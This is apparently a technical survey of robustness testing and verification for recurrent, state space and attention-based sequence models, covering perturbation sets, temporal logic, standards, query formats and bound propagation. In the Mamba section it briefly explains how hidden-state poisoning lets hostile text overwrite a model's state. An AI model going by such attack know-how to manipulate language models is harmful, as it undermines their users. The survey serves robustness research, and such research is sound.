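# Robustness testing of sequence models with attention or recurrent state

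## How memory changes what is being tested

Robustness testing checks whether a machine learning model still gives correct outputs when its inputs change, accidentally or deliberately, in ways that should not matter. Much of its vocabulary comes from work on image classifiers, which take one picture and return one label. Sequence models, which include speech recognisers, translation systems and large language models, take a stream of inputs such as sounds or words. Their output at any moment depends on earlier inputs, so they need some form of memory, and a test that ignores this memory can pass a model that fails in use.

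### Robustness without memory

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that are learned from examples during training. A feedforward network passes each input once through a series of layers, and each evaluation is independent of earlier ones. A feedforward classifier computes a score for each class and returns the class with the highest score.

Take one input $x_0$ with the correct label $y_0$, and draw a small ball around it. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) gives the usual formula for local robustness:

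$$\text{for all } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x_0\|_\infty \le \epsilon: \quad \arg\max_j f(x')_j = y_0$$

In words, every input that differs from $x_0$ by at most $\epsilon$ in each coordinate receives the same label as $x_0$. For a picture with brightness values between 0 and 1 and $\epsilon = 0.01$, each pixel may change by at most 1% of the range. Such small changes arise even without an attacker. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) mentions sensor noise and uncleaned data as causes. An adversarial example is an input inside the ball that receives a different label from $x_0$, and usually someone finds it by searching for it.

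Under distribution shift, the inputs a model receives in use come from a different source than its training data, or in different proportions, as when a model trained on daylight photographs has to work at night. The night version of a photograph lies outside any small ball around the daylight one, so testers measure accuracy on new data instead.

A verifier is a program that tries to prove the formula above. It can do this by checking that every margin, the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival, stays above zero throughout the ball. Suppose the smallest margin in the ball is 0.2. A complete method finds that value exactly. An incomplete method, as *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models* (2025) describes it, approximates the nonlinear parts of the network and obtains only a lower bound. A bound of 0.1 still proves robustness, but a bound of −0.3 is inconclusive,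 even though the network is robust. Both methods are sound, since neither ever certifies a false property, but only the complete one decides every case. The verifier in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) therefore has three possible answers: proved, counterexample found, and inconclusive.

Verifying local robustness is NP-hard, so the known complete methods can need exponential time on bad cases. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the running time of complete verifiers also rises with the number of layers. Each certificate covers only one ball, so testers generally verify a sample of inputs and treat the result as an estimate of the whole network's behaviour. Soundness is also limited in practice. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) distinguishes the theoretical network, whose parameters are real numbers, from the deployed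 one. A computer rounds after each operation, so a proof about exact arithmetic does not automatically extend to the deployed network.

### Recurrence, state spaces and attention

A recurrent network carries a hidden state $h_t$, a vector of fixed size that is its only record of the past. At every step it combines the old state with the new input $x_t$:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, use a toy recurrent network whose state is a single number: $h_t = \max(0, h_{t-1} + x_t)$. The state starts at zero and is also the output, so the inputs 0.5, 1.5, −1 and −3 produce the outputs 0.5, 2, 1 and 0. Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) add gates, which are factors between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current input and the previous state. The gates set how much old content stays, how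 much new content enters and how much reaches the output.

A state space model restricts the update so that the old state enters only linearly:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

Here $A_t$ determines what survives from the old state, $B_t$ what the new input writes, and $C_t$ what the layer reads out. In the older models of this family the three matrices are the same at every step. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, unroll that case from a zero state into a sum,

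$$y_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} C A^{t-i} B\, x_i$$

so the effect of an input depends on its content and on how many steps ago it arrived, and on nothing else.

Mamba, the best-known selective state space model, lacks this regularity. Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, write its transition as $A_t = \exp(\Delta_t A)$, where the layer computes the positive step size $\Delta_t$ from the current input. The write and read matrices also depend on the input, so the update is linear in the state but not in the inputs. For a state coordinate with $A = -1$, a step size of 0.1 keeps about 90% of the old value, and a step size of 3 keeps about 5%. Changing an input therefore changes both what the layer writes and how much of the earlier state survives, so hostile text can overwrite the state.

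Attention keeps the past in separate pieces. For each token (a word or part of a word) the layer computes a key, a value and a query, all of them vectors. It compares the current query with the stored keys, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and returns the weighted average of the values:

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values, and $d$ is the dimension of each key. Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. A language model that generates text from left to right uses only tokens up to the current position. It stores their keys and values in a key-value cache, which grows by one entry with each new token.

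Tan and colleagues distinguish history coverage, which is how much of the past can influence the memory, from addressability, which is whether a particular past item remains separately selectable. A recurrent state can cover the whole history without keeping any single token addressable. A full cache provides both, but it needs more memory and computation as the text grows.

Many current language models are hybrids, with attention layers placed among a larger number of recurrent or state space layers. In the inventory by Tan and colleagues, the largest Qwen3.8 model, from Alibaba, has three recurrent layers for every attention layer. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 uses the same ratio, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash has 34 recurrent layers and 11 attention layers. NVIDIA builds its Nemotron 3 family around Mamba-2, a later version of Mamba. For the small Nemotron-3-Nano, *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource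 LLMs* (2026) counts 23 Mamba-2 layers, 6 attention layers and 23 mixture-of-experts layers, which process each token separately, with no memory of earlier ones. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (NVIDIA, 2026) describe the larger models, which follow a similar plan.

Tan and colleagues label 17 of the 27 model releases in their 2026 records as hybrid, but that count includes models that combine different kinds of attention, such as a short window with the full context. Judging by the listed components, nine of the 17 have a recurrent state. So do five of the eleven strong open-weight models in their September 2026 comparison, and all eleven keep some form of attention over stored tokens. Testing methods for purely recurrent networks therefore apply to part of most of these hybrids, but rarely to the whole of a leading model.

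Names can mislead in the other direction too. The recurrent part of Kimi K3 goes by the name Kimi Delta Attention, yet its memory is a matrix $W$ of fixed size. As *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) sets out the update, the layer first shrinks each key dimension of the matrix by its own factor (a diagonal matrix $D_t$). It then checks what the shrunken memory would return for the current key $k_t$, and writes only the difference from the desired value $v_t$, scaled by a number $\beta_t$. Collecting the terms gives

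$$W_t = W_{t-1} D_t (I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top$$

This update has the same form as the state space update. It multiplies the old memory by an input-dependent matrix and adds a new term. For robustness testing, it belongs with Mamba rather than with attention.

### Two small calculations

The simplest recurrent model with an interesting error behaviour is $h_t = a h_{t-1} + x_t$, with one number as its state. Let every input carry an error of 0.01, always in the same direction. Each later step multiplies an old error by $a$ once more, so after $T$ steps the state is off by

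$$0.01\,(1 + a + a^2 + \dots + a^{T-1}) = 0.01\,\frac{a^T - 1}{a - 1}$$

For $a = 0.9$ and 50 steps this comes to about 0.10, and it never exceeds 0.10 for any sequence length. For $a = 1.05$ it is about 2.1 after 50 steps and about 26 after 100. The input error is the same size in both models, but by step 50 the error from step 1 has shrunk to 0.00006 with $a = 0.9$, while with $a = 1.05$ it has grown to 0.11 and is the largest single contribution.

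In real networks, a nonlinear function can stop errors from growing, and errors of opposite sign partly cancel unless an attacker chooses the signs. Mamba's usual parameterisation keeps $A$ negative, so the decay factors stay below one and, for fixed inputs, a disturbance of the state fades within the layer. But an error in the inputs also changes the decay factors, and the simple sum omits this effect.

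For attention, take $n$ tokens. One of them has a score that exceeds the others by $g$, and the other $n - 1$ scores are equal. The weight of the exceptional token is

$$\frac{e^g}{e^g + n - 1}$$

With $g = 5$ and $n = 100$, the weight is 0.60, so one token out of 100 supplies 60% of the average. The weight is sensitive to the score, falling to 0.36 at $g = 4$ and rising to 0.80 at $g = 6$. How far the output moves also depends on how much the token's value differs from the other values.

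Nothing in this formula decays with distance, so a token from the start of a long document gets the same weight as the latest one if their scores are equal. But a given advantage yields less weight in a longer document. At $n = 10{,}000$, the same advantage of 5 yields a weight of only 0.015, because the 9,999 small terms in the denominator add up to more than the one large term. To hold half of the total weight, a token needs an advantage of $\ln(n - 1)$, which is 4.6 for a hundred tokens and 9.2 for ten thousand.

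### Where the feedforward picture stops working

The ball of radius $\epsilon$ is defined in a space with a fixed number of coordinates. Inserting a word into a sentence changes that number, so the original and altered sentences lie in different spaces, and the set of allowed changes needs its own definition. Whether a property holds can also depend on the length of the sequence, even when the network and the range of inputs stay the same, so Jacoby and colleagues attach a time bound to each verification query. In their toy network, if all inputs lie between −3 and 3, the output after $t$ steps is at most $3t$. The output therefore stays below 16 for the first five steps, but six inputs of 3 in a row bring it to 18.

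Recurrent models also apply the same weights at every step. In an ordinary feedforward network, a layer that magnifies an error does so once, but in a recurrent network the magnification repeats with each new input, as with $a = 1.05$. A tester can copy the network once per time step and treat the result as one long feedforward network. According to Jacoby and colleagues, this adds $(t - 1) \cdot n$ nodes for $t$ steps and $n$ memory units. It also makes the network deeper, and complete verifiers handle depth badly. But the shared weights also help, because a fact proved about one step for every state in some set holds again whenever the model is in that set.

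Transformers, which are built from attention layers, also reuse their weights across positions, but the number of layers between input and output does not depend on the length of the text. Errors feed back into the model only during generation, when each output token becomes part of the next input.

Because the output depends on history, an input has no single correct response. In the toy network, the input −1 gives an output of 1 at the third step, where the state was 2, but it would give 0 as the first input. A test case therefore has to fix the state or the cache along with the input. The harm from an error may also appear late. Suppose the model with $a = 1.05$ has an error of 0.01 in its first input only, and its decision flips once the state is off by 0.05. No decision is affected until step 34, so a test that checked only the output right after the disturbance, as one would with an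 image classifier, would miss the failure.

A sequence model's memory either has a fixed size and loses information, or grows with the context. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) cites this difference as the reason for using few attention layers. During generation, a Mamba-2 layer stores a state of constant size, while an attention layer has to work over a cache that lengthens with every token. According to the published dimensions of Nemotron 3 Ultra, a model with 550 billion parameters, the state of one Mamba layer consists of 256 × 64 × 128 numbers, about 2.1 million, whether the context holds ten tokens or a million. One attention layer stores 512 numbers per token, so it holds more than the Mamba layer after 4,096 tokens and reaches 512 million numbers at the model's full context of a million tokens.

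A fixed-size state cannot represent every long history distinctly. Two documents that differ in one detail may leave nearly the same state, in which case a state space layer cannot supply that detail for a later question, because it cannot go back to the earlier tokens. A full cache preserves the detail, but it also preserves any hostile sentence, and each additional token competes for attention weight with the one that matters. Hybrid models can fail in both ways. Their attention layers might recover what the recurrent layers have lost, but Le Mercier and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test for each model.

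## Specifying correct behaviour for sequences

A robustness claim about an image classifier needs a picture, a label and a radius $\epsilon$. For a sequence model, the corresponding claim is

$$\text{for all } h_0 \in H_0 \text{ and all } x' \in P(x): \quad f(x', h_0) \text{ is acceptable}$$

Here $x = (x_1, \dots, x_T)$ is the original sequence, $H_0$ is the set of hidden states in which the model may start, and the perturbation set $P(x)$ contains the changed sequences that the claim covers. Two testers who define these differently can correctly reach opposite verdicts on the same model.

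### Which changes to allow

If $I$ is the set of positions that may change, then $x'_t = x_t$ for every $t$ outside $I$. In a chat log, for example, $I$ might contain the user's words but not the operator's instructions. The direction of a change can matter as much as its position. In *Qualitative and Quantitative Model Checking Against Recurrent Neural Networks*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested a tiny recurrent network on a sequence of three inputs, each a pair of numbers. Lowering the first number of the last input by up to 0.2 never changed the predicted class, but raising it by up to 0.1 sometimes did. A ball includes changes in both directions, so a test at radius 0.1 would have shown only that the class could change.

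A budget can apply to each step or to the whole sequence:

$$\|x'_t - x_t\|_\infty \le \epsilon \ \text{ for every } t \qquad \text{or} \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} \|x'_t - x_t\|_\infty \le B$$

In the earlier one-number model $h_t = a h_{t-1} + x_t$, run over 50 steps, a per-step budget of $\epsilon = 0.01$ and a total budget of $B = 0.5$ allow the same amount of change altogether, but the total budget lets an attacker put all of it into the most damaging step. With $a = 0.9$ that is the last step, and the error in the final state is 0.5, compared with 0.10 under the per-step budget. With $a = 1.05$ it is the first step, and the error is about 5.5, compared with 2.1.

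Numeric noise suits audio samples and sensor readings. Words are discrete, so for text a tester usually lists the permitted edits. Under word substitution, each word $x'_t$ comes from a list $S(x_t)$ that contains the original word and its substitutes. With four substitutes for each word of a ten-word sentence, the perturbation set contains $5^{10}$ sentences, about 9.8 million. If at most two words may change, it contains 761. Insertions and deletions change the sentence's length, so the natural limit is on edit distance, $d(x, x') \le k$, where $d$ is the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sentence into the other. For reordering, let $\pi(t)$ be the new position of word $t$. The limit $|\pi(t) - t| \le 1$ permits only swaps of neighbouring words.

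All such lists assume that the edit leaves the correct answer unchanged, which is sometimes false. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *NLP verification*, automatically generate edits that imitate typing errors and grammatical slips, such as changing "Are you a robot?" to "Are you a robt?". Another edit switches a verb between positive and negative. This does little harm in a question about whether the user is talking to a chatbot, because the user still wants to know the same thing. In their medical data, however, it would turn "pain when straightening knee" into "no pain when straightening knee", so they don't use it there.

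### Starting state, length and timing

If the software resets a model before each input, the set of starting states $H_0$ contains only the reset state. A model that runs continuously starts each test in the state left by earlier inputs, so $H_0$ has to be larger, for instance all states with every coordinate between −1 and 1. In the toy network of Jacoby and colleagues, the input −1 can produce any output from 0 to 1 if the previous state can be anywhere between 0 and 2. A larger $H_0$ makes the claim stronger and harder to prove. It may also include states that no real history produces, and a counterexample that starts in one of those may never occur in use.

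The maximum length is a condition $T \le K$. If the perturbation set permits insertions, $K$ has to leave room for them.

An attacker who alters a live stream chooses each change using only the inputs so far, $\delta_t = g(x_1, \dots, x_t)$, while an attacker with a recording can use the whole sequence, $\delta_t = g(x_1, \dots, x_T)$. This difference does not affect a proof over the whole perturbation set, which covers every changed sequence regardless of how the attacker chose it, but it can change the result of an attack experiment. For example, if only one reading out of ten may be altered, an attacker with the full recording can pick the moment when the model's score is closest to the threshold, while an attacker on a live stream has to act before knowing whether a better moment will come. A failed live attack is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than a failed attack on the recording.

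A robustness claim can cover only the last output, $y'_T = y_T$, or every output, $y'_t = y_t$ for all $t \le T$. Checking the last output is enough for a program that reads a whole film review and then labels it. A brake controller needs every output checked, because one that errs for half a second and then recovers could still produce the correct last output.

### Temporal logic over real numbers

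Many requirements lie between these extremes. An alarm should sound within two seconds of a fault, or a vehicle should reach its lane and then stay in it. Temporal logic is a formal language for statements of this sort. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, use a version whose basic statements are linear inequalities $c^\top x \le d$ about a state made of real numbers. In their setting $x$ describes an environment, such as the position and speed of a vehicle, and neural networks with memory act on it. Larger formulas come from the usual "and", "or" and "not", together with operators for time:

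| Formula | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $\bigcirc \varphi$ (next) | $\varphi$ holds at the next step | $\bigcirc (v \le 30)$: at the next step the speed is at most 30 |
| $\Box \varphi$ (always) | $\varphi$ holds now and at every later step | $\Box (v \le 30)$: the speed never exceeds 30 |
| $\Diamond \varphi$ (eventually) | $\varphi$ holds now or at some later step | $\Diamond (v \le 0)$: the vehicle stops at some point |
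| $\psi\, \mathcal{U} \varphi$ (until) | $\varphi$ holds now or later, and $\psi$ holds at every step before that | $(v \le 30)\, \mathcal{U}\, (p \ge 100)$: the speed stays at most 30 until the vehicle passes position 100 |

The operators can be nested. $\Diamond \Box \varphi$ means that $\varphi$ eventually becomes true and stays true, while $\Box \Diamond \varphi$ only requires $\varphi$ to hold infinitely often. A system satisfies a formula if every run that starts from an initial environment state and an initial hidden state in the chosen sets satisfies it.

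Hosseini and colleagues call a formula bounded if "next" is its only operator for time. "Always", "eventually" and "until" make it unbounded, unless they carry a time limit. With a limit of $k$ steps, "until" becomes a finite combination of "next" formulas:

$$\psi\, \mathcal{U}^{\le k} \varphi \;=\; \bigvee_{i=0}^{k} \Big( \bigwedge_{j=0}^{i-1} \bigcirc^{j} \psi \;\wedge\; \bigcirc^{i} \varphi \Big)$$

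For some $i$ up to $k$, then, $\varphi$ holds after $i$ steps and $\psi$ holds at each step before. (The printed expansion in the paper has $\psi$ and $\varphi$ the other way round, against its own definition in words.)

Hosseini and colleagues show that an algorithm can decide every bounded formula for systems that linear inequalities can describe piece by piece, which include networks whose only nonlinear operation is $\max(0, z)$. No algorithm can decide every unbounded formula for these systems, though some methods settle individual cases. For the toy network with inputs between −3 and 3, the limit of 16 over five steps is a bounded claim. The claim that the output always stays below 16 is unbounded, and it is false.

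No finite test run can refute a requirement that an event eventually happens, because the event might still come at the next step. To make the requirement testable, the tester has to set a deadline, such as "within 200 steps". A requirement that a property always holds needs no deadline, because a single finite run can refute it.

Liang and colleagues designed their logic for recurrent networks and for sequences that end. The symbol $x$ stands for the current vector and $\mathsf{X}x$ for the next one, so a single inequality can compare two moments: $\mathsf{X}x \ge x$ means that no coordinate falls from this step to the next. They write a verification problem as a triple

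$$(\varphi \,\{N\}\, \psi)_k$$

which is true if every input sequence of length $k$ that satisfies $\varphi$ makes the network $N$ produce an output sequence that satisfies $\psi$. Local robustness fits this form, with the perturbation set as $\varphi$ and the unchanged label as $\psi$. "Always" in this logic means "up to the end of the sequence", so it is a bounded claim, whereas the same word in the logic of Hosseini and colleagues covers an infinite future.

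If a triple is false, Liang and colleagues also compute how nearly it holds. They tested three temporal properties on networks with at most six hidden units, random weights and sequences of three numbers. "If the inputs never fall, the network chooses the second class" was false, with a score of 0.174. "If the second input is at most zero, the score of a given class falls at every step" scored 0.694, and "if the first input is no larger than the second, the network chooses the second class" was true. Because the weights were random, these results show what the logic can express, not how trained models behave. The scores are shares of the volume of reachable outputs, not of the inputs. A network that behaves correctly on 90% of its inputs would therefore score only 0.1 if those inputs mapped to an interval of length 1 and the rest mapped to a separate interval of length 9.

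### Stability and sensitivity in ISO/IEC 24029-2

A logic can express a requirement, but it does not determine which input changes the model should ignore. Part 2 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), the international standard on formal methods for this purpose, addresses this with two properties. Stability is the extent to which the output remains the same when the inputs change, and sensitivity is the extent to which it varies. According to a note in the standard, a more stable network is less likely to change its output when the change in the input is noise. The note on sensitivity describes a more sensitive network as "less likely" to respond to informative changes, which contradicts the definition and appears to be a mistake. The draft circulated for comment, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness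 of neural networks* (2022), more sensibly describes sensitivity as responding when the change is informative.

A specification needs both properties because stability alone is easy to achieve. For example, a keyword detector that never responds is perfectly stable. In text, the size of an edit also does not separate noise from information, because the word "no" in the knee example is as short as many typing errors. A tester therefore needs one list of edits that should leave the output unchanged and another of edits that should change it.

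Under the published standard, a stability criterion must define at least the input domain, the output space and the expected property, and must hold over the whole domain, not just on test examples. Comparisons between networks require the same task, domain and objective. For sensitivity, the tester measures how much the output varies and which inputs cause the variation, then compares the result with prior knowledge of how the system should behave. ISO/IEC advises against stability properties for chaotic systems, except as a way to compare networks. This affects recurrent models that forecast such systems, because a good forecast should diverge after a tiny change in the starting data. A separate part of the series, ISO/IEC 24029-3, covers statistical methods.

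The standard gives text as an example of an unbounded domain, because the number of valid English sentences is infinite. It also treats the length of each sentence as bounded, and the maximum length can serve as an attribute that describes the domain. The robustness specification should set bounds on attributes. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words and at most 20 words per sentence, the number of word sequences is finite, but at about $10^{80}$ it is too large to enumerate.

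This bound is not enough for a model with memory, because a conversation can contain any number of short sentences and the hidden state or key-value cache may depend on all of them. The specification also needs either a limit on the number of sentences or a set $H_0$ large enough to include the states that earlier sentences can produce.

### Why a ball around an embedding is a poor stand-in for paraphrases

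Verifiers for neural networks mostly work on regions of continuous space, such as a ball around an image. A ball can also be drawn around a word's embedding, the vector a language model uses to represent the word, but nearly every point in it corresponds to no word because the vocabulary is finite. Suppose "good" has the embedding (1.0, 0.2), "great" has (1.4, 0.5) and "bad" has (0.8, −0.1). A ball of radius 0.1 around "good" contains no other word, so a certificate for it covers no other wording. A ball of radius 0.5 includes "great", but it also includes "bad", which is closer to "good". Real embeddings have the same problem, because words with opposite meanings appear in similar contexts. No radius around the words of "Are you a robot?" will reach "Am I speaking with a person?", because the two questions have different numbers of words.

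Casadio and colleagues avoid the length problem by using a second network to turn each whole sentence into one vector. A small classifier then decides, for example, whether the user has asked if the chatbot is human. Most vectors still correspond to no sentence, a problem they call the embedding gap. They measure verifiability, the percentage of regions in which a verifier proves that the label is constant, and generalisability, which reflects how many new variants of the sentences fall inside the verified regions. When the regions are balls, improving one measure worsens the other, since small balls are easy to verify but contain hardly any sentences.

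Casadio and colleagues instead generate variants of a sentence by character edits, word edits and machine paraphrase. They embed them all and enclose the resulting points in a box, which runs in each coordinate from the smallest value among the points to the largest. The convex hull, the tightest convex shape around the points, would fit better, but it is infeasible to compute in high dimensions. Because a box can include a lot of empty space, they also rotate it to follow the points. For example, the box around (0, 0) and (1, 1) is the whole unit square, but a box rotated by 45 degrees can shrink to the segment between them.

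In their experiments, these boxes were more verifiable and more generalisable than balls. Based on a comparison of volumes, the gain came partly from better size and partly from better shape. Training the classifier against the worst points inside the boxes generally helped more than standard adversarial training or extra training examples. Using stronger paraphrases during training made the classifier easier to verify without reducing generalisability.

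Despite these improvements, the guarantee is narrower than "robust to paraphrase". The proof covers the classifier but not the network that computes the embeddings, which is the part that processes a sequence. To find out whether the certificate covers a new paraphrase, someone has to embed it and check. The paraphrases can also change the meaning of the original sentence. When Casadio and colleagues asked the chatbot Vicuna to rephrase "How long will I be contagious?", one result was "How many years will I be contagious?". Vicuna also turned a question about whether the user was talking to a human into one about whether the listener enjoys conversation. If the embedding of such a sentence lies inside a verified box, the classifier is guaranteed to give it the wrong label. Casadio and colleagues therefore propose reporting the rate of these embedding errors alongside the other two measures.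 They check the paraphrases with human judges and automatic similarity scores.

### Relations between runs

Some requirements compare two outputs of the same model, so nobody has to know the correct answer. Inserting irrelevant text should make no difference:

$$f(u\, z\, v) = f(u\, v) \quad \text{for every } z \in Z$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the two parts of the original text and $Z$ is a list of harmless insertions, such as a sentence about a museum's opening hours in the middle of a medical question. The tester has to choose $Z$ with care, since a sentence that is irrelevant to one question may answer another.

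A second relation concerns streaming, where a program passes the first $s$ frames of a $T$-frame recording to the model, keeps the state $h_s$, and continues with the rest. If $y_t$ are the outputs from passing the whole recording in one call and $\tilde{y}_t$ are the outputs from streaming, they must satisfy $|y_t - \tilde{y}_t| \le \tau$ for every $t$. For a recurrent network that processes frames only in forward order, exact arithmetic would give identical outputs, so any difference beyond rounding indicates a fault, such as software that clears the state between calls. If a model also uses later frames, its outputs may legitimately differ near frame $s$, so the tester has to allow a delay before comparing them.

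A model that gives the same wrong answer twice passes both tests. Casadio and colleagues mention earlier work on a relation that partly addresses this weakness. Under this relation, a model should not become more confident when words are removed from its input. A model that ignores most of the text can easily pass the insertion test and still fail this one.

To prove a relation, a tester has to state it in a query language that verifiers accept. The common one is VNN-LIB, and queries in version 1.0 covered one network with one input and one output. Users who needed two runs merged two copies of the network into a single file. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object that merging prevents verifiers from sharing bounds between the copies, and that the verified file is no longer the deployed one. In version 2.0, a query can declare several networks. The keyword `equal-to` marks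 two declarations as the same model file, and `isomorphic-to` marks models with the same structure but different weights, such as a model before and after retraining. Roy and colleagues give global robustness and monotonicity (raising an input never lowers the output) as properties that need several declarations of one network.

The same feature can chain the steps of a recurrent network. In the following fragment the second declaration is another copy of the first, and the last line feeds the state from step 1 into step 2:

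```
(declare-network step1
  (declare-input  x1 float32 [1])
  (declare-input  h0 float32 [1])
  (declare-output y1 float32 [1])
  (declare-output h1 float32 [1]))
(declare-network step2
  (equal-to step1)
  (declare-input  x2 float32 [1])
  (declare-input  g1 float32 [1])
  (declare-output y2 float32 [1])
  (declare-output h2 float32 [1]))
(assert (== g1[0] h1[0]))
```

Each step needs its own declaration, so a query can express only bounded formulas. Inserted text is also awkward to handle because Roy and colleagues require equal networks to have inputs of the same shape, which means the shorter text must be padded to the length of the longer one.

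Adoption of the new format has been quick. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that every regular-track benchmark had a version in it. The tools could read most of these versions and used the old format for the rest. The competition also changed how it handles rounding. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted a slightly looser one. In 2026 the input of a counterexample had to meet the specification exactly. If the output met it only to within $10^{-4}$, the tool still received full points, but the result did not count against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues describe this as a compromise, since cases very close to the boundary can still depend on the software that runs the network.

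### A specification for a keyword detector

A device that listens for one spoken keyword is a convenient example because, as Casadio and colleagues note, raw sound can be treated as continuous. Adding small numeric noise to a recording therefore produces another recording. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Model | Recurrent network with a state $h_t$ of 64 numbers and a score $s_t$ between 0 and 1 after each frame, in 32-bit arithmetic as on the device |
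| Input | Audio with 16,000 samples per second in frames of 10 milliseconds, so $x_t \in [-1, 1]^{160}$ |
| Detection | $D_t$ means $s_t \ge 0.8$ |
| Maximum length | $T \le 300$ frames, or three seconds |
| Initial states | Every coordinate of $h_0$ lies between −0.05 and 0.05, to allow for background sound since the last reset |
| Positions | Every frame may change |
| Budget | Each sample changes by at most 0.002 and stays within $[-1, 1]$, with no total limit |
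| Kind of change | Numeric noise only, without insertion, deletion or reordering of frames |
| Attacker | Knows the whole recording in advance |
| Recordings with the keyword in frames $b$ to $e$, where $e + 20 \le T$ | No detection before the keyword, and at least one by 200 milliseconds after its end: $\bigwedge_{t=1}^{b-1} \neg D_t \,\wedge\, \bigvee_{t=b}^{e+20} D_t$ |
| Recordings without the keyword | No detection at any frame: $\bigwedge_{t=1}^{T} \neg D_t$ |
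| Sensitivity | For each keyword recording, the same speaker also records a similar-sounding word in its place, and the detector must stay silent |
| Inserted background | After the insertion of $m \le 50$ frames of background sound before the keyword, the keyword formula holds with $b + m$ and $e + m$, provided the total length stays within 300 frames |
| Streaming | Scores from calls of ten frames each, with the state carried over, differ from those of a single call by at most $10^{-4}$ at every frame |
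| Result | For each noise requirement and recording: proved, counterexample or inconclusive |

Verifiers search for violations, so a tester first negates the keyword formula. A violation is an initial state and a noisy recording that lead either to a detection before frame $b$ or to no detection from $b$ to $e + 20$. In VNN-LIB 2.0, this query needs one declaration of the network per frame, up to 300 linked copies. A device that listens all day processes 8.64 million frames. It must stay silent as long as nobody speaks the keyword, and because this requirement has no natural time limit, expressing it takes an unbounded formula.

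## Verifying recurrent networks over a fixed number of steps

The keyword detector specified above handles at most 300 frames per recording, so a verifier can unroll it into one feedforward network of 300 linked copies. Unrolling adds $(t-1) \cdot n$ nodes, which is $299 \cdot 64 = 19{,}136$ for this detector's 64 hidden units. Jacoby and colleagues consider unrolling practical mainly for small networks and short inputs because of this growth, so they use invariants instead. The other methods in this section keep the unrolled network but compute only bounds on its scores.

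### Bounds carried through time

Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *POPQORN*, extended this approach from feedforward networks to recurrent classifiers. Take a network that reads two inputs and then scores the classes:

$$z_t = W_h h_{t-1} + W_x x_t + b, \qquad h_t = r(z_t), \qquad F = W_F h_2 + b_F$$

Here $r$ is the activation function, such as ReLU ($\max(0, z)$) or $\tanh$. The vector $z_t$ is the pre-activation, and $F$ holds one score per class. Each input may vary within a ball of radius $\epsilon$.

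The verifier first computes an interval $[l, u]$ for every coordinate of $z_1$. For example, if a neuron has two inputs with weights 2 and −1, and each input can change by up to 0.05, its pre-activation changes by at most 0.15 in either direction.

Next comes the linear relaxation of the activation function. A ReLU neuron whose interval lies entirely above zero passes its value on unchanged, and one whose interval lies entirely below zero outputs zero, so neither needs an approximation. If the interval crosses zero, the verifier encloses the bent curve between two parallel lines:

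$$s\,z \;\le\; \max(0, z) \;\le\; s\,z + g, \qquad s = \frac{u}{u - l}, \quad g = \frac{-l\,u}{u - l}$$

For $\tanh$, the verifier uses two suitable lines in the same way. These lines give bounds on $h_1$, which the verifier uses to compute intervals for $z_2$, and so on through the sequence.

Backward substitution then starts from the scores. To bound a score from above, the verifier replaces each coordinate of $h_2$ by its upper line where the weight is positive and by its lower line where the weight is negative. This leaves an expression that is linear in $z_2$, and therefore in $h_1$ and $x_2$. Replacing $h_1$ in the same way gives

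$$F_j \;\le\; c_0 h_0 + c_1 x_1 + c_2 x_2 + k$$

where the row vectors $c_t$ and the number $k$ collect the weights, slopes and gaps. The largest value of the right-hand side over the perturbation set has a closed form. If each coordinate may change by $\epsilon$, it is the value at the original inputs plus $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of all entries in $c_1$ and $c_2$. Swapping the upper and lower lines gives a lower bound. Longer sequences need one more substitution per step.

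Substitution keeps track of what two quantities have in common. Suppose two hidden units have the values $x + 2$ and $x + 1$, with $x$ between −1 and 1. Substituting these expressions shows that their difference is always 1. Using only their intervals, 1 to 3 and 0 to 2, gives a lower bound of −1 on the difference.

The final margin test can lose this advantage again. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) requires the lower bound of the true class's score to exceed the upper bound of every rival's. Passing this test proves robustness, but if the two units above were class scores, the test would fail even though the first class always wins. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) avoids this loss by bounding the difference between the two scores directly.

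### How early looseness spreads

Lin and Hong illustrate the procedure with a two-step network. One neuron at step 1 has a pre-activation between −0.04 and 0.09, and one at step 2 has a pre-activation between −0.02 and 0.05. The formula above gives a gap between the two lines of 0.028 for the first neuron and 0.014 for the second.

When the gaps occur matters more than how much they differ in size. The gap at step 2 enters the scores directly, but the gap at step 1 first passes through the recurrent weights, which can magnify or shrink it at every further step, as they do with an input error.

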